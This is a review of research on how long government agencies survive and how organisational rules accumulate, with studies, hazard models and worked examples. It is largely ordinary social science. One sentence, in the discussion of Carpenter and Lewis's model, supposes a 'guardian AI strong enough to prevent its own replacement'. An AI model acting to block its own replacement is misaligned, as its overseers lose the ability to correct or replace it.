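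*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) points out that Kaufman's method misses agencies that were created and abolished between his two lists, such as one founded in 1933 and abolished in 1943. The 246 newer agencies are counted only because they survived until 1973, so any death rate that includes them, such as 27 out of 421, makes agencies look more durable than they are. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, which may be easier to abolish than those inside a department.

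Lewis instead followed agencies from their start. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the government's official handbook, to list those created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions, international bodies, and educational and research institutions. Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis reports this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent. The agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so an agency's risk of ending was about 3.8 per cent a year, more than ten times Kaufman's figure.

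Much of the difference comes from how each man defined an agency's death. Kaufman counted an organization as alive as long as the boundary around the group of people in it remained unbroken, even if its name or duties changed. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on.

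An office of 300 people might move to another department, take a new name and exchange some of its duties for others, while the same people go on working together. Kaufman would count the office as a survivor, but Lewis would count a death. If this happened every fifteen years, Lewis would count three deaths in fifty years and Kaufman would count none.

Real closures fall between this example and complete abolition. When Congress ended the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. In the same period, it ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency and moved most of its staff and functions to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions, so it would probably count as dead under either definition. *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public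 Organizations*, a later paper on American agencies by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, suggests that Kaufman may have been too conservative and that Lewis's criteria may have biased his results towards a higher death rate.

Different definitions probably explain only part of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's survival rates. The organizations Kaufman traced from 1923 had already survived their first years, while Lewis tracked every agency from its creation and included some that Congress had always meant to be temporary.

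Kaufman's definition is better for testing Downs's claim about self-preservation, because officials who keep their jobs, rank and colleagues under a new name have kept most of what Downs thought they wanted. Lewis's definition is more useful for studying how much control politicians have, which was his subject. He found that the risk to an agency rises when its opponents gain power. In the early 1950s, for example, both American parties agreed that outsiders had improperly influenced the Reconstruction Finance Corporation's loans, but the Democrats wanted to reorganize the agency and the Republicans wanted to abolish it.

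### How politicians learn which agencies to abolish

The termination hazard is the chance that politicians abolish an agency at a given age, if it has survived that long. If 100 agencies reach the age of five and four of them are abolished that year, the hazard at five is 4 per cent. Downs states that older bureaus are less likely to die, which implies that the hazard is highest just after creation and falls steadily with age.

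Other political scientists had given reasons to expect the opposite. The politicians who create an agency try to protect it from their successors. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* describes how Congress has given some agency heads fixed terms, written their qualifications into law, and let some agencies bypass the president's normal budget review. If such protection works at first and weakens as the original supporters leave office, the hazard should start low and rise.

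Carpenter and Lewis proposed that an agency's risk of being abolished rises and then falls as it ages. In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how good it will be and can find out only by watching it. The agency may defect, by doing something the politician did not want, or fail, by botching something they both wanted done. The politician learns little from good work, because newspapers seldom report it.

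Carpenter and Lewis treat these events as a Poisson process, the standard mathematical description of rare events that happen at random but at a fixed average rate. If an agency has λ bad events a year on average, the chance of exactly k of them in t years is

P(k) = e^(−λt) (λt)^k / k!

An example with invented rates shows why politicians are slow to learn whether an agency is sound. A sound agency has a bad event once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1), and a poor one has one every two years (λ = 0.5). After two years, the sound agency has an 82 per cent chance of a clean record, but the poor one still has a 37 per cent chance. After ten years, the chances are 37 per cent and less than 1 per cent. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of soundness after two years but strong evidence after ten.

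Bad events also differ in how much they cost the politician, who keeps a running account:

excess losses = losses so far − (yearly losses from an average agency × the agency's age)

The politician abolishes the agency when its excess losses first pass a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of abolition because abolition is practically irreversible, whereas a politician who waits can still abolish the agency later. The threshold therefore includes the value of waiting to learn more.

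Suppose an average agency causes losses of 1 unit a year and the threshold is 6 units of accumulated losses above that average. An agency that loses 2.2 units a year will pass the threshold after about five years, and one that loses 1.5 after about twelve, though luck will affect the timing. One that loses 0.8 units will probably never reach it. The hazard is close to zero at the beginning, when there is hardly any evidence against any agency. It rises as evidence builds up against the worst agencies and falls once most of them have gone.

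Agencies in Carpenter and Lewis's model do nothing to save themselves. The model assumes that each agency's rates of defection and failure stay the same for life, so old agencies are safer as a group only because politicians have already removed the bad ones. Older groups of agencies would be safer even without any learning. If half of a group faced a 10 per cent risk every year and the other half 1 per cent, the risk for the whole group would fall from 5.5 per cent in the first year to about 2.2 per cent after twenty, although no single agency had become safer.

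Downs attributed the same decline to things agencies do, such as building ties with the people they serve. An abolition rate that falls with age is therefore weak evidence that agencies get better at protecting themselves. The model also assumes that someone outside the agency can abolish it, which would not be true of a guardian AI strong enough to prevent its own replacement.

### What the American records showed

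Carpenter and Lewis tested the three predictions on a corrected version of Lewis's list. It contained 398 agencies, not counting those that Congress had meant to be temporary, and 227 of the 398 had ended by the close of 1997. The hazard rose to a peak at about five years and then fell unevenly. It rose again briefly at 28 years, but few agencies in the sample had lived that long.

They then fitted a statistical model in which the hazard either always falls, as Downs implied, or rises and then falls. The hazard always falls if one parameter of the model is above 1, and rises first if it is below 1. The estimate was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, which is strong evidence against Downs if one of the two shapes is right.

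A more flexible model, with a separate estimate for each of the first 20 years, gave weaker support. The hazard was highest in years two and five, with no clear difference between them. It was clearly lower in several later years, including the ninth and tenth, but by years 18 and 19 it was about as high as in year five, though those estimates were much less certain. The early rise separates the learning theory from Downs's, and it depends heavily on the first year being safer than the fifth. In this model that difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent.

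The age at which agencies are most at risk of termination is also uncertain. Carpenter and Lewis give 5 years in their summary, 5 to 12 years across their fitted curves, and 12 years as their best estimate in the conclusion. Whichever is right, Downs may have been wrong about an agency's first years but broadly right about the later ones, since the learning theory also predicts that the risk falls after its peak.

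Surprisingly, they also found that agencies were safer when the government was short of money. They estimated that an agency facing large deficits throughout its life would be over 15 percentage points more likely to survive for 50 years than one facing surpluses. Closing an agency costs money at first, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save it. The government has to pay severance and help staff to move, and may have to spend money elsewhere to win over the agency's supporters. If the law still requires the work, someone else has to do it. Hazel O'Leary, the US Secretary of Energy, told Congress in 1996 that most of her department's programmes would continue even if it abolished the department. She cited an estimate that an earlier plan to abolish it would have saved only $3.5 million, from her own office and staff.

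The evidence for the effect of deficits is weaker than the evidence for the shape of the hazard. Governments sometimes merge several small agencies into a large new one when they have money to spend, which would add to closures in good years. When Carpenter and Lewis allowed for the number of agencies created each year, the effect of deficits shrank and fell short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level in all three of their main models.

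The hazard was also more than 60 per cent higher when one party held both the presidency and Congress than when the parties shared power, because agencies are easier to abolish when the president and Congress agree. It was about 60 per cent higher under a president from a different party from the president in office when the agency began. But the result for divided government was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured politicians' ideological positions instead of their parties.

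An agency's lifespan depends partly on events it has little influence over, such as elections, and partly on how it was created. Agencies created by an act of Congress were considerably safer than those created by a president's order, which a later president can cancel. An agency's long survival therefore doesn't prove that its officials fought well for it.

### Agencies outside the United States

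Fewer researchers in Europe now treat an agency as simply alive or dead. The newest cross-national study, *Political time in public bureaucracies* (Fleischer, Bezes and Yesilkagit, 2023), examined how long structures last inside the ministries of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. It tested several political explanations, including ideological change between cabinets, polarization in parliament, and prime ministers new to office.

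*Between life and death*, an older comparison of French, German and Dutch ministries from 1980 to 2013, found considerable reorganization that the overall trends in size don't show. A ministry may therefore look stable from outside while its parts merge, split and move. This is some evidence against complete inertia, although a reorganized section can keep applying the same rules.

*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies from Britain, the United States and elsewhere. The share of organizations that ended ranged from 37 to 75 per cent, over periods of very different lengths. The annual rate ranged from 0.4 per cent in an Irish study to 3.1 per cent in a British one. These annual rates are the total share divided by the number of years in the study, which understates the risk where many agencies began late in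 the period. That method gives 1.2 per cent a year for Lewis's agencies, whereas their risk was 3.8 per cent for each year they existed.

Definitions of an agency's death varied as much as they had between Kaufman and Lewis. The British study with the highest rate counted 109 endings among 153 agencies in 23 years. It did not count a change of name as a death, but it counted the end of an agency's governance structure, meaning its managers' formal roles and whom they answered to. Kuipers and colleagues noticed that researchers interested in political control tended to choose definitions that produce many deaths, while those interested in organizations' own histories chose ones that produce few.

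With that caution, the review supports Downs more than the American hazard curve does. Four of the five studies that tested old age found that it improved an organization's chances of survival, and the other found no effect. For the first five years, four studies found new organizations at greater risk, as Downs implied, two found them safer, and one found no difference. Two of three studies found a higher risk between about five and ten years, when the original supporters may have left office and the organization has not yet found new ones.

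Greasley and Hanretty (2016) studied British agencies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, 58 per cent of which ended in that time. Higher than average public debt made closure less likely for very young and for older agencies, but more likely for those in their third to seventh years. If that is right, a shortage of money doesn't protect agencies in general, but it may lead governments to cut those that are old enough to have made enemies and too young to have secure support. Another study in the review found no significant effect of budget pressure.

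Businesses, unlike bureaus, face a market test. The Santa Fe Institute's *Company mortality* (2015) reports that publicly traded companies die at the same rate whatever their age. But companies do not seem to disappear faster than government agencies. When Glor (2013) compared death rates from 21 published studies of whole populations of organizations, the American federal government had the highest average and the private sector came second. She had expected the reverse. The problems of definition apply here too, since a merger may count as a death in one study and not in another, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that bureaus are nearly immortal.

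### Whether rigid agencies live longer

An agency might live a long time because it adapts or because it resists change, and Downs's work contains arguments for both. He wrote that bureaus survive if they are "agile enough to undertake new and more viable functions before it is too late", but he also expected them to become less flexible with age.

Organizational ecologists, who study populations of organizations much as biologists study species, argue that inertia is safer than change. Customers and politicians value reliability and accountability, and a major reorganization puts both at risk. Leaders also seldom know enough to choose the right change, and circumstances often shift before they finish carrying it out.

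If flexible organizations die sooner than rigid ones, most old organizations will be rigid even if none of them has stiffened with age. A researcher who compared old and young agencies at a single moment could not distinguish this effect from Downs's life cycle. That would require following the same agencies over time.

Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter*, followed 142 independent US agencies between 1933 and 2011, 74 of which ended. Each year's *Government Manual* contains a statement of every agency's purposes, and the researchers recorded each one added or dropped. Forty-two agencies never changed their statement, and 13 changed it at least 20 times.

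Overall, neither changing an agency's mission nor leaving it alone had a statistically significant effect on survival. This result supports neither the theory that agencies must adapt to survive nor the theory that old agencies survived because they were inert.

The timing of a mission change seemed to matter. Agencies that changed their mission in the year before Congress or the president altered their legal position had more than seven times the usual hazard of termination. Those that changed it two years afterwards had about an eighth of the usual hazard. Boin and colleagues concluded that an agency does best to wait for clear orders and then follow them. They suggested that an unprompted change may attract political attention or give the impression that something is wrong.

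Some of these agencies may have rewritten their purposes because they were already in trouble and could see Congress preparing to act, since a change counted as early only if an intervention followed it. Early changes were also rare, occurring in only about 1 per cent of the 4,885 yearly records.

A mission statement is also an imperfect measure of flexibility, because an agency can rewrite it and carry on as before, or keep it for forty years while replacing all its methods. Boin and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities and recommended detailed case studies to find out what agencies actually do.

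Evidence on whether change improves performance is also divided. Boin and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which adaptability made agencies modestly more effective, and a 2009 study of Texas school districts in which reorganization made performance worse. Neither result concerns agency age, but the Texas result fits Downs's argument that refusing to change can be rational.

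## Counts of how rules accumulate

Downs predicted that bureaus would acquire more rules as they aged. Researchers can test this more directly than his claim that bureaus become harder to change, because they can use dated archival records to find when officials added, revised or repealed each written rule. But the result depends heavily on what they count.

### What to count

The simplest method is to count the laws, regulations or numbered sections in force each year, but a one-line change to a fee then counts as much as a new tax code. Counting words or pages accounts for length, but the result also depends on drafting habits. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations*, a review of this research by Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, cites a finding that the same provision of European Union (EU) law led to statutes of different lengths in different member states. The statutes tended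 to be longer in countries with more lawyers.

Texts can also grow because officials explain themselves more. Laws that the European Commission proposed in the early 1990s averaged about 1,000 words, and those it proposed in 2021 averaged more than 4,000. The number of paragraphs and other structural elements in each rose from about 25 to more than 75. But these elements include recitals, the opening passages that give a law's reasons and impose no duties.

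Some researchers therefore leave out sentences that constrain nobody. Others count restrictions, usually by searching for words such as "must" and "shall". According to the Washington Examiner's *Patience is still a virtue in the regulatory process*, the Code of Federal Regulations, which compiles the rules of US federal agencies, grew by 143 per cent, from 70,792 pages in 1975 to 171,943 in 2015. The number of restrictions in it not quite doubled, from about 600,000 in the late 1970s to more than 1 million in 2014. Counting restrictions is still crude, because a duty that applies to three factories counts as much as one that applies to every employer.

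Hinterleitner and colleagues see advantages in a method that ignores length. The researcher draws a grid with a row for each policy target, such as sulphur dioxide emissions, and a column for each policy instrument, such as a legal limit, a tax or a subsidy. A square is full if the government uses that instrument on that target. Italy's environmental policy filled 5 per cent of its grid in 1976 and 37 per cent in 2018. On a hypothetical grid of 50 targets and 12 instruments, that would be an increase from 30 full squares to 222.

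One landmark law can fill dozens of new squares, while rewording an old law fills none. But the grid doesn't measure how strict a rule is, so a government could cut a pollution limit by 90% without changing any squares. It also leaves out an agency's internal procedures, which are a large part of what Downs had in mind.

None of these methods separates useful rules from red tape, the usual name for rules an organization doesn't need. The public administration scholar Leisha DeHart-Davis uses "green tape" for rules that help an organization work well. A hospital that doubles its rulebook may have added infection controls or duplicate forms, and only someone who knows hospitals could tell which.

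### Whether rules breed rules

The idea that "rules breed rules" goes back to Max Weber. A new rule needs definitions, exceptions and guidance for the people who apply it, and officials then have to reconcile it with all the others. In the strongest version, growth is proportional to the number of rules already in force. If an organization starts with 100 rules, and each year adds three for every 100 in force and repeals 1 per cent, its total grows by 2 per cent a year. It would have about 720 rules after a century and about 40 billion after a thousand years, so something must slow the process down.

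Schulz (1998) studied the records of a large American research university and found that the more rules the university had, the fewer new ones it produced. He attributed this to the way organizations learn. Officials write a rule when they meet a problem that no existing rule covers, and staff then apply that rule to similar problems. As rules accumulate, fewer unfamiliar cases reach the people who write them.

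Osadchiy describes two ways this happens. Rule-makers hesitate to write a second solution to a problem that already has one, since the two might conflict. Staff also stretch old rules to fit new cases. Suppose a university pays for travel to conferences where the traveller presents a paper, and a lecturer applies for money to chair a session. If the treasurer decides that chairing is close enough to presenting, nobody has to write a rule for chairs. The next applicant can point to that decision, and after a few years the treasurer may routinely approve trips the written rule doesn't cover.

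The university in this example has gained a precedent without lengthening its rulebook. Counts of written rules exclude precedents, so a count can stay flat while interpretations of the rules keep accumulating. Schulz thought that stretching old rules reinforces them because staff get too little practice with alternatives, much as in Levitt and March's competency trap. Osadchiy argues on theoretical grounds that repeated stretching can also undermine a rule, until the gap between text and practice is so obvious that someone rewrites the rule.

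Ageing staff who resist all change, like Downs's conservers, might also explain why fewer new rules appear, but two findings that Osadchiy cites make this less likely. In Schulz's data, the university wrote more new rules after suspending old ones, perhaps because the problems the old rules had dealt with still needed solving. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people often suspend a rule to replace it. The second finding comes from Beck and Kieser's study of a German bank that had 246 personnel rules and changed them 655 times in 18 years. They expected revisions to become rarer as the number of rules grew, but found no support for this. Staff who resisted all change would presumably have revised rules less often as well as written fewer new ones.

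*The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) studies Stanford University's written rules on matters from tenure to purchasing. A Finnish review of the book, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (Vakkuri, 2002), reports that Stanford added more rules than it removed between 1891 and 1987, but that the growth was not exponential. Removing old rules made room for new ones. Schulz worked on both studies, so the book is only partly independent support for his earlier result.

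Stanford grew from about 500 students to more than 12,000, but its size was not directly related to how many rules it had. March, Schulz and Zhou suspected that earlier researchers had confused the effects of an organization's size with those of its rules' history. They divided that history into regimes, periods during which the basic framework stayed the same. One began in 1961, when Stanford introduced an administrative guide. The university wrote and revised fewer rules during a regime than when the whole framework changed, apparently because the people in charge thought the rules of their own period were sensible.

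The more often Stanford had revised a rule, the more likely it was to revise that rule again, and it tended to change related rules at about the same time. The average revision rate for an old rulebook may therefore hide a mix of rules that officials adjust constantly and rules that nobody has looked at for decades.

A body of rules can even shrink. In *Weber and Legal Rule Evolution* (2005), Jennings, Schulz and colleagues tracked every section of a regional water law over 90 years. Both the number of sections and the amount of text declined overall, but the law repeatedly expanded slowly and then contracted suddenly. The expansion came mostly from legislators revising existing sections, and court rulings, changes in political parties and shocks such as war contributed to it. By the end, the law was tighter and its parts were more specialized.

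Hinterleitner and colleagues list this study among those that document growing rule stocks, although it found the opposite over the full period. The confusion is understandable, because a study of only one of the slow expansions would have found steady accumulation. Few counts of rules cover 90 years, so some of the growth found in shorter studies may be the early part of a similar pattern. However, a statute can become shorter because the government has moved details into regulations, and a count of the statute's sections would not show that move.

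### A model of the rule stock

Schulz's result changes what one should expect over the long run, as a model with invented numbers shows. Let N be the number of rules in force, and suppose that the organization writes

new rules per year = 30·e^(−N/400)

With no rules at all, it writes 30 a year. With 400 it writes about 11 a year, and with 800 about four. If it also repeals 1 per cent of its rules each year, the stock stops growing when

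30·e^(−N/400) = 0.01·N

which gives N ≈ 626. At that point it adds and repeals about six rules a year.

If the organization repeals nothing, the stock never settles. Starting from no rules, after t years it has

N = 400·ln(1 + 30t/400)

This curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The table compares it with the curve for an organization that writes 30 rules every year, regardless of how many it already has.

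| Invented organization | Rules after 100 years | Rules after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 new rules every year, no repeal | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 30 new rules every year, 1% repealed | about 1,900 | 3,000 |
| Fewer new rules as the stock grows, no repeal | about 860 | about 1,730 |
| Fewer new rules as the stock grows, 1% repealed | about 600 | about 626 |

Learning of the kind Schulz described therefore restrains growth more than a modest rate of repeal does. But slow growth isn't necessarily a sign of health. After a thousand years, the organization that learns but never repeals writes a new rule only about once every two and a half years, so its rule count would look stable on a graph. It still applies all 1,730 of its rules, half of which date from its first 103 years.

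The model also shows that different causes can produce the same number of rules. If outside problems arrive twice as fast, so that the organization starts by writing 60 rules a year instead of 30, the stock settles at about 804. It settles at the same level if problems arrive at the original rate but officials repeal only half a per cent of existing rules a year. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would need to record additions and repeals separately. Once the stock settles, the organization adds and repeals eight rules a year in the first case and only four in the second.

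Real organizations are less regular than the model. The water law shrank in sudden steps, which the model would not produce. Demand for rules also varies from year to year, often because someone outside the organization has written a new rule.

### Rules that start outside the organization

*Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) uses archives and interviews to examine how outside rules lead Gasunie, the Dutch gas network company, to write its own. It traces cascades of rule-making from international bodies to the national government and then to the company. Each level has to translate the rule above it into instructions for its own people, which can create red tape as a by-product. The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, is a large example of the same process. The law has 906 pages, and Hinterleitner and colleagues report that agencies later added about 10,000 pages of regulations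 to specify how to carry it out.

This is compatible with Schulz's finding. He studied how one university's existing rules affected its writing of new ones, whereas Gasunie's case concerns rules at one level leading to rules at another. A university may write fewer rules as its own rules accumulate and still have to write several more when a legislature passes a law on research safety.

Stanford's history shows both processes. New administrative rules there followed cuts in public funding, new government regulation, rising student numbers and new departments. New laws also led to new academic rules. But changes in federal law affected revisions only to existing administrative rules, not to academic ones, over which the faculty had gained more power early in the twentieth century.

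The people who write the rules may matter as well. In *Ecology of National Rule Birth*, van Witteloostuijn and de Jong (2010) studied Dutch higher-education law from 1960 to 2004. They assumed that the existing rules, the make-up of the group that writes new ones, and the institutions in which that group works jointly determine how many rules a country produces. Osadchiy found that UNESCO's World Heritage programme took longer to change its rules between 1977 and 2004 when the rule-makers came from more varied cultures.

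The Danish evidence is much broader than any of these cases. For *How Politics Shapes the Growth of Rules*, Jakobsen and Mortensen (2015) collected all Danish laws and administrative rules from 1989 to 2011 and sorted them into 20 policy areas. They concluded that breeding alone could not explain the changes and that party ideology and shifts in the political agenda also affected growth. They could detect no difference between the influence of politics on administrative rules and its influence on laws. This is surprising because ministries write the administrative rules, so the habits of officials should be most likely to appear there.

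Parties of the right as well as the left can add rules. In the United States, according to research that Hinterleitner and colleagues cite, Democrats have done more to expand environmental policy and Republicans more to expand criminal justice policy. Voters who dislike big government still ask for action on particular problems. Even liberalization can add rules. A country that legalizes prostitution and treats it as an ordinary business then has to regulate it as one, and several countries that decriminalized abortion wrote detailed conditions for when it is legal.

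Legislative bargaining also adds rules, because a bill usually has to get past several committees, parties or chambers, and each can demand an exception or an extra provision before letting it through. Individual psychology may contribute too. In experiments from 2021, people trying to improve something tended to look for things to add and overlooked things to remove, even when removing something would have worked better. That tendency would favour accumulation in any organization run by people, whatever its age.

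### More policies with the same staff

The most recent international comparison is *Conclusion*, the last chapter of Knill, Steinebach and Zink's (2025) book on how governments carry out policies. It reports that environmental policy portfolios in six countries grew by an average of 662 per cent between 1976 and 2020. Social policy portfolios grew by 28.3 per cent. A portfolio is the set of targets and instruments a government uses, as in the grid described above.

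The two percentages differ partly because environmental policy hardly existed in the early 1970s. A country that went from 5 filled squares to 38 would show growth of 660 per cent, while one that went from 60 to 77 would show 28 per cent, even though it added about half as many squares. The figures are also weak evidence about ageing bureaus, because environmental agencies were among the youngest in government during this period and had the fastest-growing workload.

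Administrative capacity, meaning the staff, money and expertise to carry out policies, did not keep up. In all six countries it stagnated at best, and in many cases it declined. Agencies respond by neglecting or delaying some tasks to get others done, which Knill and colleagues call policy triage. England's Environment Agency, for example, decided in 2021 to stop attending pollution incidents it classed as having little or no impact. Some of its officers objected that they usually could not tell how serious an incident was without going to see it.

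An overloaded agency and an ossified one can look the same from outside. An agency that takes two years to answer an application may be following outdated procedures, or it may have three inspectors where it needs ten. More staff would solve the second problem but not necessarily the first. Counts of rules also include those that nobody has time to enforce, so the number of rules that affect people's behaviour may grow more slowly than the number in force.

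Knill and colleagues found less triage where politicians could not easily blame the agency for failures, where the agency could obtain more money or staff, and where its employees were committed enough to find ways of coping. Denmark's environmental agency requires policymakers to assess whether a new regulation is feasible before they adopt it. Ministries in Portugal and Italy often give agencies new tasks without the money or people to carry them out. Social agencies generally did better than environmental ones, partly because voters quickly notice when a benefit payment doesn't arrive.

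*When policies pile up* (Goltings, 2026) describes a project in which Knill examined social and environmental policy in 25 countries and found accumulation in all of them. Accumulation was greater where the officials who design policies had less contact with those who carry them out. In Scandinavia, new policies usually came with enough capacity to carry them out, but in Italy and France they tended to exceed the capacity available.

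Accumulation can therefore do harm even if each policy is worthwhile. Hinterleitner and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that additional environmental policies improved the environment only where administrative capacity grew with them. A bureau whose capacity does not keep up becomes less effective because legislators give it more work than it can do, even if its officials are not timid and its rules are not obsolete.

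### Whether procedure has slowed American rulemaking

American lawyers use "ossification" in a narrower sense, to mean that federal agencies find issuing regulations so slow and costly that they give up or look for ways round the process. To make a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, and respond to the important ones in the final version. The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that courts, presidents and Congress had added so many requirements to this process since the 1970s that it had seized up.

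If he was right, rules about making rules had accumulated until agencies could no longer adapt. Precedent would have caused this rigidity, because many of the requirements came from court decisions. Old rules would also be harder to repeal, since an agency generally has to go through the same process to repeal a rule as to make one.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested the argument on the records of the US Department of the Interior, which manages federal land and wildlife. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years up to 1975 with those after. If rulemaking had ossified, the department should have issued fewer rules, abandoned more proposals, taken longer to finish the rest, and turned to informal substitutes such as press releases.

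Three of these four predictions failed. The department produced over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period. It completed nearly 88 per cent of its proposals, compared with nearly 89 per cent before. The researchers found no general rise in informal substitutes, though they could track only some of them.

But rules did take longer. Before 1976 the department completed about 80 per cent of successful proposals within 200 days and 90 per cent within roughly a year. Afterwards it completed only about 40 per cent within 200 days and needed roughly two years to reach 90 per cent. Yackee and Yackee thought this was tolerable, since only 17 rules took five years or more, and pointed out that the public gained something from the delay. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the service's only response to the public's comments on one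 rule was that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it spent nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in a Washington park.

In the same issue of the journal, Richard Pierce, a law professor who had long accepted the ossification thesis, objected that the study left out the time agencies spend on a rule before they publish a proposal (*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, 2012). Agencies do much of the work at that stage because courts may reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. In a study of 90 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency, the stage before the proposal lasted four years on average and the stage after it lasted a year and a half. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior Department and estimated that most of its rules took six to eight years in total.

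That estimate is too high, even if the ratio is right. It starts from two years after the proposal, which was enough for about 90 per cent of rules, but most took less than one year. Applying the same ratio to one year gives a little under four. The ratio also comes from rules on toxic air pollution, which are unlikely to resemble a change in park signs.

Pierce's objection to the mix of rules is stronger. He conceded that agencies can issue routine rules quickly. He thought the problem affected the hundred or so economically important and disputed rules that the federal government issues each year, and that an average over thousands of minor rules would hide it. He also admitted that he and others had often described the thesis too broadly, and that nobody had systematically studied a large number of these important rules.

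He also thought 1975 was the wrong dividing line, because courts had begun adding requirements in the 1960s and the Supreme Court removed some of them in 1973 and 1978. He suggested a comparison with the years before 1906, when courts seldom reviewed what agencies did. In the 1850s, a federal board took only five years to adopt the measures needed to make steamboat boilers safer. But an earlier dividing line wouldn't explain why the Interior Department became slower after 1975. If the Supreme Court had mainly made rulemaking easier, the department should have become faster, unless other requirements outweighed the change.

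Evidence from other agencies mostly favours the sceptics. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) had already examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that agencies still issued many rules fairly quickly, and that procedural requirements might even speed rules up at first, though this effect could fade or reverse as a proposal got older. A review on the legal website Jotwell mentions a study of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies. The study concluded that the courts had not significantly hindered the agencies in achieving their goals.

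Legal writers still rely on the thesis. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses it to argue against writing new rules for each new technology, on the ground that agencies will be unable to update them. The evidence suggests that ordinary rules are delayed but still issued. Whether the same is true of the most important rules is still open. Yackee and Yackee also acknowledged that the counts miss any rule an agency wanted but never proposed because it expected opposition.

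### Ageing and outside demand

The Interior Department's records also help test whether bureaus accumulate rules because they age. Its four main rule-writing agencies all existed throughout the period, so they aged by the same number of years. If age were the main cause, their output should have moved in roughly the same direction.

The Fish and Wildlife Service issued over 170 per cent more rules a year after 1975 than before, mainly because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it the job of deciding which species to protect. Its rules on other subjects stayed at about 16 a year. The Bureau of Land Management also became more productive. Proposals fell by 28 per cent at the Bureau of Indian Affairs and by 20 per cent at the National Park Service. Congress was paying less attention to both agencies for much of this time, and their budgets were shrinking.

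The Bureau of Mines, a smaller agency in the same department, changed even faster. It usually proposed three or four rules a year. After an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968, Congress passed a mine safety law. The bureau then proposed 11 rules in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 12 in 1972. The government later moved the bureau's safety work to another agency, and the bureau proposed three rules in all of the 1980s. It was founded in 1910, so it was about 60 years old when it proposed the most rules.

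These figures cover the rules that agencies proposed or issued, not the old ones that remained in force. On additions, they agree with the Danish and Stanford studies. New rules come mostly from outside the organization, through laws, accidents, court decisions and changes of government. Nobody has measured the exact share that comes from outside, and it would be hard to measure because an agency may have wanted a law for years before an accident led to its passage.

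An organization's existing rules affect how many new ones it writes in response to problems. They create a need for new rules to clarify them, but they also cover many new cases that would otherwise need rules of their own. In Schulz's data the second effect was stronger. An ageing organization may therefore write fewer new rules than a young one facing the same problems, contrary to the usual picture of a bureaucracy that writes rules ever faster. This is consistent with Downs, because the older organization could still have more rules in force.

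Schulz's proposed mechanism does not depend on what officials want for themselves. When applying an old rule to a slightly new case, a clerk with no interest in promotion would reduce the need for new rules as much as an ambitious one. If agencies do accumulate rules as they age, it is probably because old rules stay in force, which depends on how often anyone repeals them.

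## Attempts to remove old rules

An old rule may stay in force because nobody has looked at it for years, or because somebody wants to keep it. Repeal schemes help to distinguish these explanations. If neglect were the only cause, governments would only need to make agencies review their rules periodically, since officials would have no reason to defend the pointless ones they found.

### A duty to review

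The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires American agencies to review, within ten years, any rule that heavily burdens a large number of small businesses. In a 2006 article cited in Nou and Stiglitz's *Regulatory Bundling* (2019), Michael See accused agencies of "willful blindness" to this requirement.

When agencies ignore a duty to review their old rules, this shows little about what the reviews would achieve. But it shows that agencies can neglect reviews as easily as they neglect the rules themselves, especially if they lose nothing by skipping a review.

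The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, reports that in most European Union countries the department that wrote a regulation also evaluates it, and only a few countries use outside bodies. The department probably knows best why the rule exists, but it also has the most reason to conclude that the rule works. The OECD thinks outside reviewers would be particularly useful for sensitive rules and those with large economic or social effects.

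### One in, one out

A one-in-one-out scheme gives officials a reason to search for rules to repeal, because they can't add a new one until they find something to remove. Most schemes balance estimated costs rather than the number of rules. If a ministry wants a reporting duty that will cost businesses €2 million a year, it has to cut the yearly cost of existing rules by €2 million, or by €4 million under a one-in-two-out scheme.

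*Regulatory offsetting in advanced democracies* (Steinebach, Hinterleitner and Fernández-i-Marín, 2024) found that 18 countries had adopted offsetting schemes, which tie new rules to cuts in existing ones. Britain was the first, in 2011. It moved to "one in, two out" in 2013 and "one in, three out" in 2015, then dropped the scheme in 2017. Australia dropped its scheme after two years and Denmark after four. The United States began requiring two repeals for each new rule in 2017 and later cancelled the requirement (Renda, 2022). *The 7 biggest deregulation actions Trump has taken* (Klawans, 2026) reports that the current administration has ordered ten deregulatory changes for each new regulatory one.

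Ten of the 18 schemes count only costs to businesses, and just four include costs to the administration. Most therefore put no pressure on an agency to simplify its internal procedures.

Canada's government followed its scheme, but the burden on businesses still grew. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the number of requirements on businesses rose from 130,000 in 2014 to 149,000 in 2022, according to testimony published on openparliament.ca. The scheme doesn't cover statutes, official guidance or various other rules, so ministries could add to those freely.

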